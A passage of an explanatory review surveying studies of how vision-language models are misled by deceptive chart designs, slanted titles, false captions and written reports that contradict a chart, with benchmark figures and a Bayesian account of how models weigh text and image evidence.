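| Confusing colours on a map | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Truncated axis | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Two y-axes with different scales | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
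| Pie or ring chart in 3D | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Stretched or flattened chart | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| All designs | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

When a model reads the faithful chart correctly and then reverses a moderate trend, as Gemini did, that pair adds 4 to the sum. Gemini averaged 0.18 over 100 pairs, equivalent to four or five such reversals. Every model except the two Gemini models scored about 2 or more on inverted axes, equivalent to reversing a moderate trend in about half of the pairs or more.

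Inverted axes account for half of GPT-4o's overall score and about two thirds of Claude 4.5 Haiku's. Without them, Claude's average would be 0.17. For several models, then, vulnerability to misleading charts is largely vulnerability to inverted axes. Truncated axes, the best-known trick, had a much smaller effect. Qwen3-VL-32B had a second weakness in charts whose type doesn't suit the data, such as a line drawn through unordered categories, which suggests a trend where none can exist.

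Larger models were no harder to mislead. In the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model had an overall score of 0.25, while the three larger ones scored above 0.55. But a low score doesn't always mean the model read the charts well. The smallest model scored exactly 0 for truncated axes and for double axes, apparently because it gave the same answer to both charts in every pair. A model that ignored the bars would also score 0, so the score needs to be read alongside the model's error on the faithful charts.

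Mahbub and colleagues also tested whether the answers to the two charts differed significantly, and the results don't always match the scores. With unsuitable chart types, GPT-4o's error grew by 0.50, but the shift in its answers was not significant (p = 0.47). This is probably because the test detects shifts in one direction. If a design raises some answers and lowers others, the changes cancel out in the test but still add to the error.

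### At the level of guessing

Tonglet and colleagues used a broader collection of 143 questions about misleading charts, covering 17 kinds of flaw. The 19 models they tested averaged 26.4% accuracy, compared with 25.6% for random guessing. On 124 questions about faithful charts, the same models scored an average of 23.8 percentage points higher.

Misleading charts also lowered people's accuracy, from 80% to 39% on one of the test's collections and from 89% to 49% on another. But models and people don't always fail on the same charts. People did worse than models on charts with two y-axes, with 16.1% accuracy on one collection compared with 35.5% for the models.

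GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored 55.9% on misleading charts, far above the level of guessing, and 89.5% on faithful ones. That gap of 33.6 points is larger than the average gap for the older models. Better chart reading in general raised both scores without narrowing the gap. The models did somewhat better on real misleading charts than on invented ones, perhaps in part because they could recall the events.

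A model that scores at the level of guessing may have been misled by the chart rather than guessing. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, wrote their questions so that the answers can show which happened. Their benchmark, Misleading ChartQA, has 3,026 multiple-choice questions covering 21 kinds of misleading design, and each question includes the wrong answer that a reader misled by the design would choose. They tested 16 models on a sample of 605 questions, and the best, InternVL2.5-78B, got 47.95% right.

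GPT-4o answered 34.9% of questions correctly, chose the invited answer in 38.4% of cases and another wrong answer in 26.7%. The invited answer therefore made up 59% of its errors, compared with about a third if it had guessed at random. Models chose the invited answer most often on charts with reversed scales, where it made up 66.9% of answers on average and only 24.5% were right. This agrees with VisDeception's result for inverted axes, although the two studies used different charts and questions, and mostly different models.

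Chen and colleagues also included charts that mislead by what they leave out. When a chart showed only data cherry-picked to support one conclusion, models chose the answer it suggested 52.2% of the time. Such a chart has no visible flaw, so answering correctly requires recognizing that the question goes beyond the data shown.

### What a faithful twin adds

Misleading ChartQA does not include faithful versions of its charts, so it is hard to tell whether the misleading design caused an error. A model that misreads a map with confusing colours might have misread the same map with clear ones, since maps are hard for models anyway. Labelling the wrong answer that the design encourages helps, but a model can also reach that answer by an ordinary mistake. VisDeception separates the design's effect from ordinary mistakes by pairing misleading charts with faithful ones, which show how far a model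 errs without the misleading design.

One part of Tonglet and colleagues' collection also has such pairs, and the results confirm that the flaws themselves lower scores. GPT-4o scored 64.3% on the faithful charts and 23.2% on the flawed ones. Fourteen of the 19 models lost more than 20 points. The other five scored below 40% even on the faithful charts, so their scores had less room to fall.

The Deception Score is also less biased by run-to-run variation than a flip rate or a cosine distance. Those measures count any change as a difference, so variation always raises them. In the Deception Score, random changes move the answer closer to the truth about as often as further from it, so they tend to cancel out over many pairs. Variation still makes small scores uncertain, so a score such as 0.02 or −0.06 is not good evidence of an effect.

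Mahbub and colleagues deliberately left captions, annotations and other framing out of their charts. Real misleading charts often have a caption that makes the same false point as the design, and the study's scores don't measure their combined effect.

### Where words have room to act

Song and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.0 Flash give some support to the idea that a model relies more on accompanying text when it reads the chart badly. Typing the tick values into the prompt raised the score by less than one point on charts with a plain axis, which the model already read well, but by almost 15 points on charts with abbreviated numbers, which it read badly. However, the text has to supply the missing information. The model also did badly on charts with only three ticks, but typing in the tick values hardly helped there because they don't show how far a bar reaches between two ticks.

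All the typed values were correct. A false number in the same place could plausibly have done as much harm, but the study didn't test one.

Text doesn't always correct a model's misreading of a chart. Tonglet and colleagues had three mid-sized open models extract the data from a misleading chart as a table, then gave them the table together with the chart. Accuracy didn't improve significantly. When a text-only model answered from the table alone, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points. The vision-language models evidently kept following the misleading chart even with better information in the table. Text may have less influence on how a model reads a chart with an inverted axis, where it sees a clear but wrong trend, than on a chart where it sees no clear answer.

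Many of these models would find the unemployment chart unclear without printed values. A model that can't tell whether the bar for 2020 is taller than the bar for 2016 may rely on the title "Youth unemployment has risen since 2016" to decide. It could just as easily rely on a false title saying that unemployment had fallen, unless the bars were labeled "9%" and "10%".

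## Does a slanted title or a false caption change what a model reports?

Researchers tested slanted titles on people years before they tested them on models. In *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics* (2018), Kong, Liu and Karahalios showed 104 people in the United States two charts that each supported two opposite conclusions. One showed how many Syrian refugees each of a group of countries had accepted, both as a number and as a share of the country's population. The United States came third by number and last by share. The other showed the US defence budget over several decades, which had fallen as a percentage of GDP but risen unevenly in constant dollars.

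Each chart had two possible titles, both true, and each participant saw one of them. According to one title for the refugee chart, the United States had accepted more refugees than Britain, Italy, Russia and Finland combined. According to the other, it had accepted a lower percentage than Britain, Spain, Finland and Australia.

The participants looked at each chart for at least 30 seconds and answered questions about facts the title didn't cover. Later, with the chart hidden, they wrote down its main message. Of the 198 messages, 77 (39%) agreed with the slant of the title the person had seen, 24 (12%) went against it, and 97 (49%) were neutral.

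Few participants noticed the slant. At least 80% called the information neutral, whether or not the title agreed with their views, and many explained that it was only statistics. A third could not remember either title, though many of them had already given the title's content as the chart's main message. The titles had no detectable effect on opinions about refugees or the defence budget.

People can slant a title without meaning to. When Kong and colleagues asked another group to write neutral titles for the same charts, about 30% of the titles were still slanted.

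### Titles that fit the chart badly

A year later, Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019), in *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with titles that fitted the charts less well. For one group of 100 people, they drew the data supporting the title in pale dots and the opposing data in a dark solid colour. For a second group of 100, they removed the supporting data altogether, so a title about the budget falling as a percentage of GDP could appear above a line that showed only dollars. The researchers call these titles contradictory, but the titles were true and the charts just gave no evidence for them.

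| Main message people recalled | Title's data drawn faintly | Title's data missing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the general topic | 53% | 47% |
| The title's message | 34% | 32% |
| The chart's message | 14% | 21% |

People recalled the title's message more often than the chart's, even when the chart contained nothing to support it. In that group, 60% of the answers called the title appropriate. A bad fit between title and chart may reduce the title's influence by much less than half, which is the drop the researchers' comparison suggests. They compare the 34% and 32% with 65% in the 2018 experiment, but the 65% includes every message that reflected material from the title. Only 39% of the 2018 messages took the same side as the title.

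### When the chart has one obvious pattern

The shape of the data also limits how much a title can influence the pattern people see. In *How Does Title Framing Influence Pattern Identification in Line Charts?*, Lim, Pandey and colleagues (2026) showed 42 people 50 line charts from the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, for up to 15 seconds each. The participants chose the pattern they saw from seven options, such as an upward trend, a peak or an irregular line. Eleven of the charts had a very prominent feature, and on seven of these, more than half of the participants chose the intended pattern even though the title was neutral or short. When a line had several competing features, people's answers were spread over several patterns, in one case despite a long title full of statistics.

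The participants' choices varied only weakly with the title's length and type (neutral, statistical or emotive). Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.19 for length and 0.16 for type. The titles may not explain even this variation, because each chart appeared only with the title its newspaper had given it. The significance tests also treat 2,087 answers from 42 people as independent, as Lim, Pandey and colleagues acknowledge in *Quick-View Takeaways* (2026), a short companion paper.

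Most people chose the intended pattern on nine of the ten charts with titles of more than ten words. The length itself may not have helped, because the researchers had worked out the intended pattern partly from the article around the chart, and a long title may contain more of the article's content.

### True titles and multiple-choice questions

Valentim and Dhanoa ran the closest equivalent for models in April 2025. They redrew the charts from a standard chart-reading test using different chart types, ten colour schemes and two titles, for a total of 380 charts. The questions were multiple-choice, with an "omit" option. They tested GPT-4o and a Gemini model, which they call Gemini Pro 2.0 in the introduction but repeatedly call Gemini 1.5 Flash in the method section. The results probably come from 1.5 Flash, the older and smaller model.

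For example, the suggestive version of "Monthly Oil Price History in 2015" was "Oil Prices Spike Between April and June". The paper says these titles hint at findings in the charts and never calls them false, so the test used true titles that stress one feature.

Suggestive titles had a small effect in the researchers' regressions, lowering accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations and raising omissions by 0.07. A standard deviation was about 8.5 answers out of 20, so each change was roughly half an answer, or 3 percentage points. If the regressions coded titles as deviations from the overall average, as they did chart types, the gap between the two kinds of title is twice that. Chart type mattered far more. For data with several series over time, line charts raised accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations compared with stacked bars. The colours made no difference.

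Even the small effect is uncertain. A simpler test gave a p-value of exactly 0.05 for the difference in accuracy and found no significant difference in omissions. The 380 charts are variants of only nine originals, so the experiment seems to contain about nine pairs of titles. Ten colour versions of one chart add little information about its title, but the regressions count them as separate observations. The paper also concludes that the type of title does not affect accuracy, which contradicts its own regressions.

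Valentim and Dhanoa suggest that the models detected conflicts between the title and the data and answered more cautiously, but that doesn't fit titles that agree with the data. The models may instead have done slightly worse because the suggestive titles left out useful information, not because they were slanted. The oil title lost the year and the word "monthly", and a title about market share lost its percentage sign. The results aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because they don't show whether the wrong answers leaned towards the titles' claims.

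### False details in a caption

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, August 2026) tested false captions on 100 bar, line and pie charts from recent research papers, mostly on language technology and machine learning. GPT-4o rewrote each caption to include two or three false claims, about 290 in total, and human annotators reviewed the rewritten captions. About 70% of each caption stayed correct, including the chart type, axis labels and category names. False numbers were off by 20 to 40%. Other false claims misdescribed a trend or its speed, swapped a comparison or reversed a ranking. The researchers deliberately falsified secondary details, which are harder to notice than the main point.

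For the unemployment chart, such a caption might read "Youth unemployment rate in 2010, 2016 and 2020. The rate fell to 7% in 2016 before rising again." Only the 7% is wrong, and it should be 9%.

Eight models then described each chart with the false caption supplied as context. For each false claim, GPT-4o judged whether the description better matched the caption's claim or a statement of what the chart shows, with the two presented in random order. For example, a description saying that unemployment fell to 7% followed the caption, while one saying 9% followed the chart. If the description said only that the rate fell and then rose, GPT-4o could answer that the description didn't address the point, and the claim was left out of the score.

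The table shows how often the descriptions followed the caption, as a percentage of the claims they addressed. The last three columns cover three of the five kinds of false claim.

| Model | All false claims | False numbers | False trends | Swapped comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 5% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 6% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 26% | 29% | 26% |
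| Qwen3-VL-235B | 46% | 38% | 41% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% | 58% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70% | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 95% | 98% | 90% | 90% |

The two strongest models mostly relied on the chart. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 7% to 15%, so their descriptions included some of the caption's false details, but not many. Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model, repeated almost everything in the caption.

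Gemini 3.1 Pro followed captions that stated a false trend four times as often as captions that stated a false number. Reading a trend takes more interpretation than reading a single value, so a caption may influence it more. GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap, though its confidence intervals overlapped, and the weaker models showed no consistent pattern.

The prompt included an instruction to describe objectively what the figure shows and to avoid interpreting it, which probably reduced the caption's influence. Someone who asks a chatbot to "summarise this figure" gives no such instruction, so the caption could have more influence in ordinary use.

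### Better readers followed the caption less

The models that described charts best also followed false captions least. Oamen and colleagues gave every description a quality score from 0 to 100, based on a checklist of what a good description should contain. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between this score and resistance to the false captions was 0.95.

The researchers still argue that ability alone can't explain the differences and that training models to trust the supplied context is a more likely cause. Their main example is that Gemma resisted captions better than Phi-4 despite a lower quality score. But their table gives Gemma the higher score, 69.1 to 62.2, so the example supports ability as the explanation. Model size is a poor predictor of how much a model follows captions, since the middle-sized Qwen model followed them more than both the smaller and the larger one.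 Eight models are too few to rule out an effect of training, but the results fit the earlier finding that typed tick values helped Gemini 2.0 Flash most on charts it read badly.

A model that reads charts poorly could also agree with a false caption by accident. If it misreads a bar at 9% as 7.5%, the judge will find its description closer to a false claim of 7% even if the model ignored the caption. The researchers could have measured this by scoring descriptions written without a caption against the same false claims, but they report no such control. Accidental matches are unlikely to explain Phi-4's 95%, but they could make up a fair part of Qwen3-VL-8B's 57% and Gemma's 62%, because a model guessing between the true and false statements would match the false one about half the time.

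### A false caption can raise the quality score

All eight models got higher quality scores with the partly false caption than with no caption. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 78.5 to 83.0, although it followed the caption on 57% of the false claims it addressed. Gemma rose by ten points. The correct parts of the caption presumably helped the models name the axes and cover more of the checklist, which outweighed the penalty for the false details. The quality score alone therefore doesn't show the harm the captions did.

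The scores can't show how much worse the models did with the false details than with a correct caption. The paper reports that most models scored between their results with no caption and with the correct one, but in its table six of the eight models scored higher with the false caption than with the correct one. This is probably because the scores with correct captions come from all 250 figures in the benchmark, while the other scores come from only 100 of them.

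### How reliable was the judge?

People checked the quality scores but not the choice between caption and chart. Three people scored 120 descriptions, and when two of them scored the same description, they agreed closely. GPT-4o, the judge, gave scores that were 15 points lower than theirs on average, and almost 26 points lower for descriptions by GPT-5.2. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the human scores.

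The judge flagged 47 of the 55 descriptions in which people found a wrong number, but only 2 of the 30 in which they found invented content. If it missed errors as often in the caption test, the rates there would be too low. However, the judge only had to choose between two given statements in that test, which is easier than searching a whole description for invented content, so it may have done well. Nobody has compared its choices with human judgments.

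GPT-4o also wrote the false captions, so the results could have depended on its style. To check, the researchers had Mistral Large 3 write captions for 50 of the figures. GPT-5.2 followed the chart on 89% of the claims with either model's captions, so the result didn't depend on which model wrote them. The researchers didn't test in this check whether the result depends on the judge.

The rates are harder to compare between models because they leave out claims that a description never mentions. A model that avoids details can score well because it makes few specific claims, and has fewer chances to repeat a false value than a model that discusses every one. The rates also don't show how many false details to expect in a whole description.

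### False claims in the question

Oamen and colleagues also put false claims into questions about all 250 figures. Some questions gave a number that was 20 to 30% off and asked the model to compare it with another value. An answer scored 1 if it rejected the false number, 0.5 if it hedged and 0 if it accepted it. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.75, even though the prompt told models to say clearly when a question mentioned something that wasn't in the figure. When the false numbers were in captions, it had followed the chart 94% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.91 on the questions and followed the chart over the captions 95% of the time.

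The two tests use different scoring, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, GPT-5.2 may be easier to mislead with a question than with a caption. When a question contains a false number, the answer starts from it, whereas a model describing a chart can check the caption's number or leave it out.

Questions about things that weren't in the chart, such as how the results compared with a nonexistent benchmark line, were about as hard for GPT-5.2, which scored 0.77 on them. Most models did best on questions the chart could not answer, such as whether a difference was statistically significant.

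In a further test, the researchers blurred a label that couldn't be inferred from the rest of the chart and asked about it. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of cases and expressed uncertainty in 8% (an answer could do both). Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. A confident answer is therefore weak evidence that the model could read the chart. These charts had no false captions, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would use one to fill in an unreadable label.

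### Why the title test and the caption test differ

Accuracy fell by a few points in the title test, while in the caption test several models followed false claims more often than they followed the chart. The results differ partly because the titles were true, so relying on them caused no errors, whereas a model made an error every time it repeated a false claim from a caption.

The text can also affect answers more in one task than in the other. Suppose the unemployment chart has the title "Youth unemployment has risen since 2016" and the question is "What was the rate in 2010?", with 9%, 10%, 12% and 15% as the options. The title has no information about 2010, so even a model that relies on it wherever possible has to read the bar. Valentim and Dhanoa averaged over many questions like this, so any effect on the few questions that the title did concern would be hard to see in the average.

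In an open description, the model has to choose which values and trends to mention, and the caption contains some of them in sentences it can reuse. The caption test also counts only the claims that a description adopts, so questions unrelated to the text can't reduce the measured effect. A multiple-choice question about a claim in the caption might show a large effect too, but neither experiment included one.

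The title test also used the older pair of models, and its titles were part of the image, while the captions came as separate text. Because the tests differed in so many ways, the results don't show that captions influence models more than titles do.

### What nobody has tested

There appears to be no published test of how the newest models summarize charts in their own words when the titles are slanted but true. The title test used true titles but had models answer multiple-choice questions. The caption test had models write open descriptions, but its captions contained false claims. Neither included a Claude model, and both used models older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely repeated false details, which is a reason to expect the same of newer models, but this is little evidence about slant, because a summary can be slanted by omission alone.

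The experiments on people don't fill this gap. Their participants wrote from memory after the chart had disappeared, whereas a model writes with the chart still in its input. The participants also worked on other questions before recalling the message. A model might therefore depend less on the title than they did, or it might copy the title more readily because the title is still in its input.

The 2018 charts each had two true titles that supported opposite conclusions, so similar charts, ideally with invented data, would suit a direct test. A tester could ask a model to summarize each chart under both titles and under two neutral ones, then record which comparison each summary mentions first and which it leaves out.

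## Which does a model follow when a chart and a written report disagree?

Suppose a user gives a model the unemployment chart and a ministry's press release, and asks for the 2016 rate. The bar shows 9%, but the press release gives 11%. This is a conflict item, a question for which the chart supports one answer and the text another.

Either the chart or the report could be wrong. A press release could contain a typing error, or a chart could show a figure that a statistics office later revised. The most useful reply would give both numbers and point out that they disagree, but most experiments allow only a single answer.

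### "Blind faith in text"

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) argued that vision-language models have a "blind faith in text". They tested ten models from 2024 on three sets of 1,000 questions, one each on photographs, scanned documents and mathematics problems with pictures. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a short description that pointed to a wrong answer. The models received this description with the image, along with a warning that the text might contain errors.

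The researchers also asked each question with the image alone and with the text alone, and kept the questions where the model's two answers differed. Their text preference ratio is the share of the model's answers with both sources that matched its text-only answer, leaving out those that matched neither its text-only nor its image-only answer. The table gives the ratio for six of the models when the text was wrong.

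| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% |

On documents, wrong text misled some models far more than others. It cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 53.6% to 10.0%, but Claude Sonnet's only from 87.0% to 84.6%. Five of the ten models followed the text more often than the image.

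Six of the ten models relied on the text most in the mathematics set, where all ten also did worst when given only the image. This suggests that models use the text more when they can't get an answer from the image. A further analysis by Deng and colleagues supports this. Models tended to follow the text when they were confident about it and unsure about the image, and to follow the image when the reverse was true.

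Most of this evidence concerns general images. The document set comes closest to charts, and the researchers describe it as a test of chart and table understanding, but its scores cover all kinds of scanned documents.

### When the user insists

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used only photographs in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* They selected 920 multiple-choice questions that all eleven of their models answered correctly, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for a wrong option. In one photograph the highest bird is flying, and the messages claim it is sitting. One version just repeats the claim, one cites the lack of motion blur as evidence, one is written as if by an image-processing expert, and one uses emotional language.

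After a single message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 84.6% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o-mini answered only 16.3% correctly. The researchers had switched off the models' thinking modes, so the drop might be smaller in ordinary use.

Some of this drop may occur because a user told the model it was wrong, rather than because the model favors text over images. GPT-4o's results point to this explanation. It kept the right answer 80% to 87% of the time when the message offered an argument, an expert's authority or an emotional appeal, but only 26% of the time when the message merely insisted, even though insisting adds no evidence about the bird. A press release that contains a different number doesn't tell the model that its answer is wrong, so the 48-point drop is a poor guide to how models treat reports.

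### Charts with a contradictory report

In August 2026, Ghosh and colleagues published ChartQA-Conflict, which pairs 229 charts from ChartQA with written reports that support a different answer from the chart. For example, one chart shows a 2019 poverty rate of 11.8% for California, and its report gives 14.8%. Where possible, the researchers chose a number for the report that appeared nowhere in the chart, so that a model could not get it by reading the wrong label.

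They then made one source harder to read while leaving the other clean. Each source had four levels of legibility.

| Level | Damage to the chart | Damage to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | None |
| Light | Slight blur (radius 1) | 8% of characters |
| Moderate | More blur (radius 2) and some noise | 18% of characters |
| Heavy | Strong blur (radius 3), more noise, lower contrast | 35% of characters |

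In the reports, a program deleted about half of the affected characters and replaced the rest with random letters and digits.

When the chart was lightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna gave the report's number in only 3.5% of the answers that matched either source, and Gemini-3.5-Flash did so in 14.4%. Both models followed the report much more often when the blur was moderate or heavy. Damaging the report changed little because both models were already following the chart. When the report was lightly damaged, GPT-5.6-Luna gave the chart's number in 98.5% of the answers that matched either source, and Gemini-3.5-Flash did so in 94.3%.

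These two models did not automatically follow the text when they could read the chart. Their rates are close to the 11% at which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed subtly false captions. Using the report when the chart is illegible is also reasonable, as long as the model tells the user. The required answer format didn't allow models to say this, so the test can't show whether they would tell a user with a poor screenshot that the number came from the report.

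### Measuring the shift

Ghosh and colleagues also tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For these they could calculate their log-likelihood margin:

$$m = \frac{\log p(a_R)}{|a_R|} - \frac{\log p(a_C)}{|a_C|}$$

Here $a_R$ is the report's answer, $a_C$ is the chart's answer, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The model assigns the probabilities $p$ given both sources. Dividing by length reduces the advantage of shorter answers. The margin is positive when the model favours the report's answer and negative when it favours the chart's.

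Suppose "14.8" and "11.8" each take four tokens and have total log probabilities of −8 and −2. Dividing by four gives −2 and −0.5 per token, so the margin is −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5, in favour of the chart.

The next step compares the two kinds of damage. $S_{\text{chart}}$ is how far the margin moves towards the report when the chart goes from clean to heavily damaged, and $S_{\text{report}}$ is how far it moves towards the chart when the report does. The asymmetry is

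$$A = S_{\text{report}} - S_{\text{chart}}$$

If heavily blurring the chart raises the margin in the example from −1.5 to 1, $S_{\text{chart}}$ is 2.5. If heavily damaging the report lowers the margin from −1.5 to −2.5, $S_{\text{report}}$ is 1. The asymmetry is −1.5, so the model reacted more strongly to the damaged chart than to the damaged report.

All six models had a negative median asymmetry, from −0.28 for LLaVA-1.6-7B to −2.18 for Idefics3-8B. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, damaging the chart shifted the margin by 3.24, and damaging the report shifted it by 1.78.

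GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed a difference in the same direction, but their results are weaker evidence that sensitivity differs. The researchers had no token probabilities for these models, so they had to count answers. Unlike the margin, the count has a ceiling, because a model that already follows the chart about 95% of the time can move at most 5 points closer to it. The count would therefore be lopsided even if the model were equally sensitive to both kinds of damage.

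### What the small models did with a clean chart

The counts of answers from the open models show the minimum share of items on which each model followed the chart when both sources were legible, which the asymmetry alone doesn't show. Heavy blur raised the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers that followed the report by 95.7 percentage points. That share can't exceed 100%, so it was at most 4.3% before the chart was blurred, and the model must have followed the clean chart on at least 95.7% of those items. The same reasoning gives at least 92% for Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and at least 80% for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

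The result for LLaVA-1.6-7B is surprising, because Deng and colleagues tested a 7B LLaVA-NeXT, which is another name for LLaVA-1.6, and it followed wrong text 84% to 88% of the time. The figures aren't fully comparable. LLaVA-1.6-7B gave usable answers throughout on only 73 of the 229 items, and these may have been the items with the clearest charts. Also, GPT-4o wrote Deng and colleagues' descriptions specifically to lead to a wrong answer, while a report in ChartQA-Conflict lists the relevant number among others, so the model has to find it.

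InternVL2-8B, by contrast, followed the report on at least 67% of its 105 usable items, even with a clean chart. Its software shrinks every image to 448 by 448 pixels, and most of the charts were probably about 800 pixels wide, so the model may have been unable to read many of the labels.

### Would a table have done the same?

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the drawn form of the chart caused the asymmetry by replacing each chart with an image of a plain table that had the same numbers and pixel dimensions. The asymmetry stayed negative in all six models, ranging from −0.39 to −2.00, so the effect occurs even without bars or axes.

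That makes sense if the models were mainly reading the numbers printed on most ChartQA charts. Those numbers probably made the models more likely to follow the chart. If the press release said 11% and the 2016 bar had no label, the model would have to estimate the bar's height, and it might defer to the press release even if the chart weren't blurred. Running the test on charts with and without printed values could settle this.

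Heavy blur might also have destroyed more information than heavy damage to the characters. The researchers therefore measured how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy when a model had only the damaged source, and compared the shifts per unit of lost accuracy. The asymmetry stayed negative in all six models, though each estimate used only three levels of damage.

In the researchers' arithmetic test, which used mismatched word problems, five of the six models reacted more strongly to damaged text. The same models showed the opposite tendency on the other task, but the two tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

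### How far the result carries over

The prompt said that the sources conflicted and that neither should take priority, whereas an ordinary user may present one source as the main one. Changing the wording in this way changed the size of the asymmetry in four of five models in the arithmetic test, but nobody repeated that comparison on the charts.

The questions also asked only for numbers. The researchers left out questions that depended on colour, position or bar height, because every question had to be answerable from the reports too. The results therefore don't show what a model does when a chart shows a fall and a report describes an improvement, or which source it would base a summary on.

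Another limitation is that the charts contain real data while the reports contain invented numbers, so the models may have favoured the chart because they remembered the data. Memory can't fully explain the results, though, because the models switched to following the report once the chart became illegible. The tests also ran GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning and Gemini-3.5-Flash with very little, and their developers have both since released stronger models.

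### Declining and inventing

A test can also count the answers that follow neither source. Catapang (2026) did this in *When Image and Text Disagree* with CMC-Bench, whose 3,768 items come from ChartQA and from MMMU, a collection of exam questions with images. In each item, both sources support the right answer, only the image does, only the text does, or neither does. The conflicts concern facts, dates, the thing being described, or the level of detail.

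Four open models were less accurate when the image and text disagreed than when they agreed, by 0.17 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the models tended to follow the text, and these did especially badly when only the image was correct.

A model can lose accuracy by abstaining or by fabricating an answer that neither source supports. Catapang counted these separately because only the second misinforms the user. Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B fabricated an answer on 51.9%. In the unemployment example, a model that abstains might reply that it can't determine the rate, while one that fabricates might say 14%.

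An accuracy score penalises a model for abstaining whenever the benchmark counts one of the sources as correct, even though the model has no way to know which one. CMC-Bench's headline figures also combine results for charts and other images, and at least two of the four models are small, so the figures are weak evidence about how the strongest models handle charts.

### Adding up the evidence

Some models follow the text and others the image, and a single model may do either, depending on the task. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offered one rule that could account for all of this. A Bayesian observer combines what it believed beforehand with the evidence from each source, and independent pieces of evidence add up when they are in log-odds. The researchers' rule is

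$$\log \frac{p(\text{text's answer})}{p(\text{image's answer})} = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

The evidence from the text is $e_T$ and that from the image is $e_V$. Positive values favour the text's answer, so $e_V$ is normally negative. The prior, $\pi_0$, is the model's preference between the two answers when it has only the question. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ show how much the model relies on each source, and the "bias" in the paper's title means that these weights are unequal.

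Take the press release that says 11% and the bar that shows 9%. Suppose that both weights are 1, the text evidence is 2, the chart evidence is −4 and the prior is 0.5. The log-odds are 2 − 4 + 0.5 = −1.5, and the probability of following the press release is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5}} \approx 0.18$$

or 18%. If blur weakens the chart evidence from −4 to −1, the log-odds become 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the probability rises to 82%. The model has switched sources without any change in how much it trusts text or images in general.

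Now suppose the model counts text evidence at only 0.6 of its strength. The probability of following the press release falls to 9% with the clear chart and 67% with the blurred one. So even a model that favours images can follow the text most of the time if the image provides little evidence.

The same numbers can produce Ghosh and colleagues' negative asymmetry. With equal weights, destroying all the chart evidence shifts the log-odds by 4 and destroying all the text evidence shifts them by 2, so the asymmetry is 2 − 4 = −2. The rule can therefore explain the chart result if a clean chart gives the model stronger evidence than the report does. On the arithmetic problems, the text would have to give the stronger evidence. This is only a possible explanation until someone measures the evidence from each source in ChartQA-Conflict.

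### How well the rule predicts

Barua and colleagues tested four small open models on 2,765 conflicts involving documents, photographs and everyday scenes. They measured a model's prior by giving it only the question, then measured the evidence from each source by adding that source alone. They set the weights using cases where at most one source was damaged, then predicted the model's preferences on new examples, including ones where both were damaged.

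The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. An alternative rule, in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident, did much worse. Setting both weights to 1 made the predictions worse, while letting the two sources interact hardly improved them. Weights from one kind of damage, such as blurring the image, also worked for another, such as blacking out part of it.

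With clean inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, as expected, since the passages stated an answer outright while the model had to work out the image's answer. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted text only about 0.56 to 0.68 times as heavily as images, yet Qwen3.5-4B still tended to follow the text on everyday scenes. Barua and colleagues conclude that "blind faith in text" may largely reflect stronger evidence in the text.

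If the report states "the rate was 11%" and the chart has no printed values, a model may follow the report because the number is easier to read there, even if it has no general preference for text. Testing the model separately on the chart and the report would show how much evidence it gets from each.

The rule has not been tested on a set of charts, but the results on documents hint at what to expect. Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the image when documents were clean, but mild blur moved it to the text, probably because documents depend on fine detail. The percentages also need care because the researchers calculated the log-odds from average token probabilities, which only approximate how often a model would write each answer.

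### When order changes the answer

The rule doesn't account for the order of the sources, which can change the result. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a text passage and an image that supported different answers, both of which contradicted the model's memory. The images were pictures of text passages, not charts, so both sources stated their answers in words.

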